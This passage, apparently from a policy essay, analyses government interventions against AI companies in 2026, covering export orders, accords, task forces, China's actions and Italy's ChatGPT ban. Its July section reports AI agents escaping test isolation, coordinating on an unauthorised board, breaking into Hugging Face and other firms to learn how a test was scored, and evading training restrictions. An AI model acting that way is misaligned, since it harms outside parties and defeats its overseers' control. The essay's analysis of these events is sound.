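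By then, a request differed little from an order. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary path. Suppose a government review would cost a company $200 million in delayed sales, and an order like the one against Fable would cost it $1 billion. The company should accept the review if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than 20 percentage points. OpenAI's managers could reasonably have thought so after 12 June, so the request was steering backed by a threat of suppression.

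### The break-ins of July

A month after the government acted over a jailbreak that caused no known harm, AI systems attacked real companies. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

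Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, some as early as April. One of the models was Mythos 5, which Lutnick had cleared a month before.

The companies then stopped some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended outside tests of hacking skills and some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and soon announced a wider pause covering its most capable models.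 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

Unlike the government's June order, these pauses affected training. There is no public record of any government ordering them. Officials might have asked for them privately, and managers who remembered June might have wanted to act before they were forced to. But the companies announced the pauses as their own decisions, and they could also decide to end them.

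The government may have held back partly because the danger seemed to have passed. The attack on Hugging Face was over by the time anyone outside OpenAI knew whose agents had carried it out. Export control would also have been awkward to use, since the agents had been running on their developers' own systems and no foreigner was using them.

Another possibility is that the agencies recognised one danger and not the other. Export officials are there to keep American technology from foreign hackers, and they had a form letter for it, but no office had the job of stopping a company whose software had attacked somebody during a test. If this explanation is right, a government may react faster to a minor danger that fits its routines than to a more serious one that does not. That would be a reason to doubt that the state will recognise transformative AI when it arrives.

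The break-ins were also the kind of warning event that Aschenbrenner and others expected to change officials' minds. They were public and embarrassing, and the systems' developers confirmed them. Washington responded only mildly. But nobody died and Hugging Face recovered, so the break-ins don't show how officials would react to a disaster.

### What Washington did next

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House accord. Trump called it "morally binding". Breaking it would not be illegal, but a company that did so would risk the President's anger, which may worry a large contractor.

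Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton. Its members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group is to consult AI companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to produce a report, which means the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Trump did not announce any power for it to halt a project, but it puts Clayton, who heads the intelligence agencies, in regular contact with the companies and in direct contact with the President. If those agencies found something alarming, their warning would pass through fewer officials before reaching the President.

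The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack cannot have been the original reason.

In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete face-recognition algorithms that it had trained on the pictures of users it had misled. In principle, the FTC could also demand that a frontier company delete a model. It would need to show that the company had broken consumer law while building the model, and such cases usually take years. By early December, the FTC had not announced any action against a frontier company.

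In November the Justice Department announced its own task force. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memorandum of 13 October, which directs the group to coordinate prosecutions and prevent misuse of the technology by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in "fraud or other unlawful conduct". The task force is also supposed to propose rules that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". In Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche promises that American innovators will continue to drive development.

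A private team that trained a dangerous model without breaking any law might not interest these prosecutors. They might take notice if the team had stolen its chips or hacked someone else's computers, and could then stop the project for reasons unrelated to how powerful the AI was.

### China

The Chinese government has mostly tried to keep its AI companies and their staff from leaving. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets there. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports.

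Officials went further with Manus, a start-up whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for more than $2 billion, and China's commerce ministry began a review in January 2026. In March the *Financial Times* reported that two of the founders visiting China could not leave the country, and in April the government ordered the parties to undo the sale. Manus was legally a foreign company by then, but moving abroad had not put its founders beyond the government's reach.

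China also restricts products. ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some of the characters users had created before new rules on humanlike AI services took effect in July 2026, according to the *South China Morning Post*.

None of these measures ended a project. Chinese officials wanted DeepSeek's staff to keep working in China, and they objected to Manus's American owner rather than to its software. They steered both companies with methods that an American court would probably not allow, and they could use the same methods to stop a private project very quickly. China also publishes much less about its security decisions, so foreign newspapers might never report a project that it closed quietly.

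### Earlier bans on chatbots

*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the June order as the first government intervention that led a company to suspend general access to a model. That is true of worldwide access, but Italy had done much the same within its own borders three years earlier.

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, because it doubted that the company had a legal basis for doing so and because children could use ChatGPT without an age check. OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to everyone in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check and explaining to users how it handled their data. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok for several weeks because people were using it to make sexual images of others without their consent.

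The Italian case closely resembles the Fable order. A regulator with a narrow legal power made a demand the company could not meet immediately, so the company shut the product down, changed it a little and restored it within a month. Officials in neither country needed a special AI law. The Italian authority never claimed that ChatGPT was powerful enough to threaten the state, which suggests that governments will interrupt an AI product over fairly ordinary concerns.

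### What the record shows

| Act | Kind | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's order to OpenAI, 2023 | Suppressing, for four weeks | Access to a product in Italy |
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act, February 2026 | Close to seizing, if carried out | Military use |
| Exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | Steering | Sales to the Pentagon and its contractors |
| China's reversal of the Manus sale, April 2026 | Steering | Ownership |
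| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order, June 2026 | Suppressing, for 18 days | Access to two finished models |
| Request over GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Steering | Timing of a release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Steering | Internal controls, voluntarily |

Governments steered AI companies more often than they suppressed them. Both acts of suppression in the table were short, and each ended in a compromise that left the company free to build more capable AI. Officials seem to have wanted a safer or more obedient product, so they had no reason to continue once they had it.

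The Fable order nevertheless shows that a government can interfere quickly. Lutnick acted three days after the launch, against one of the most valuable private companies in the world, on evidence that many experts found weak. Anthropic's lobbyists, lawyers and powerful investors did not prevent the order. The company had too much to lose to ignore the letter, even over a weekend while it argued.

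Anthropic's obedience also makes the case a weak guide to whether a government could stop a small private group. Anthropic turned its models off within hours because it had customers, foreign staff and a stock market listing to protect. A few dozen people working in secret would have none of these. They would have no product for Amazon to test, and Lutnick would not know where to send a letter.

The record may also be incomplete. Commerce's letters to individual companies are confidential, and the public learned of this one because Anthropic announced it the same evening. The four House members asked whether the department had sent similar letters to other AI developers. A small company could have received one and complied without telling anyone.
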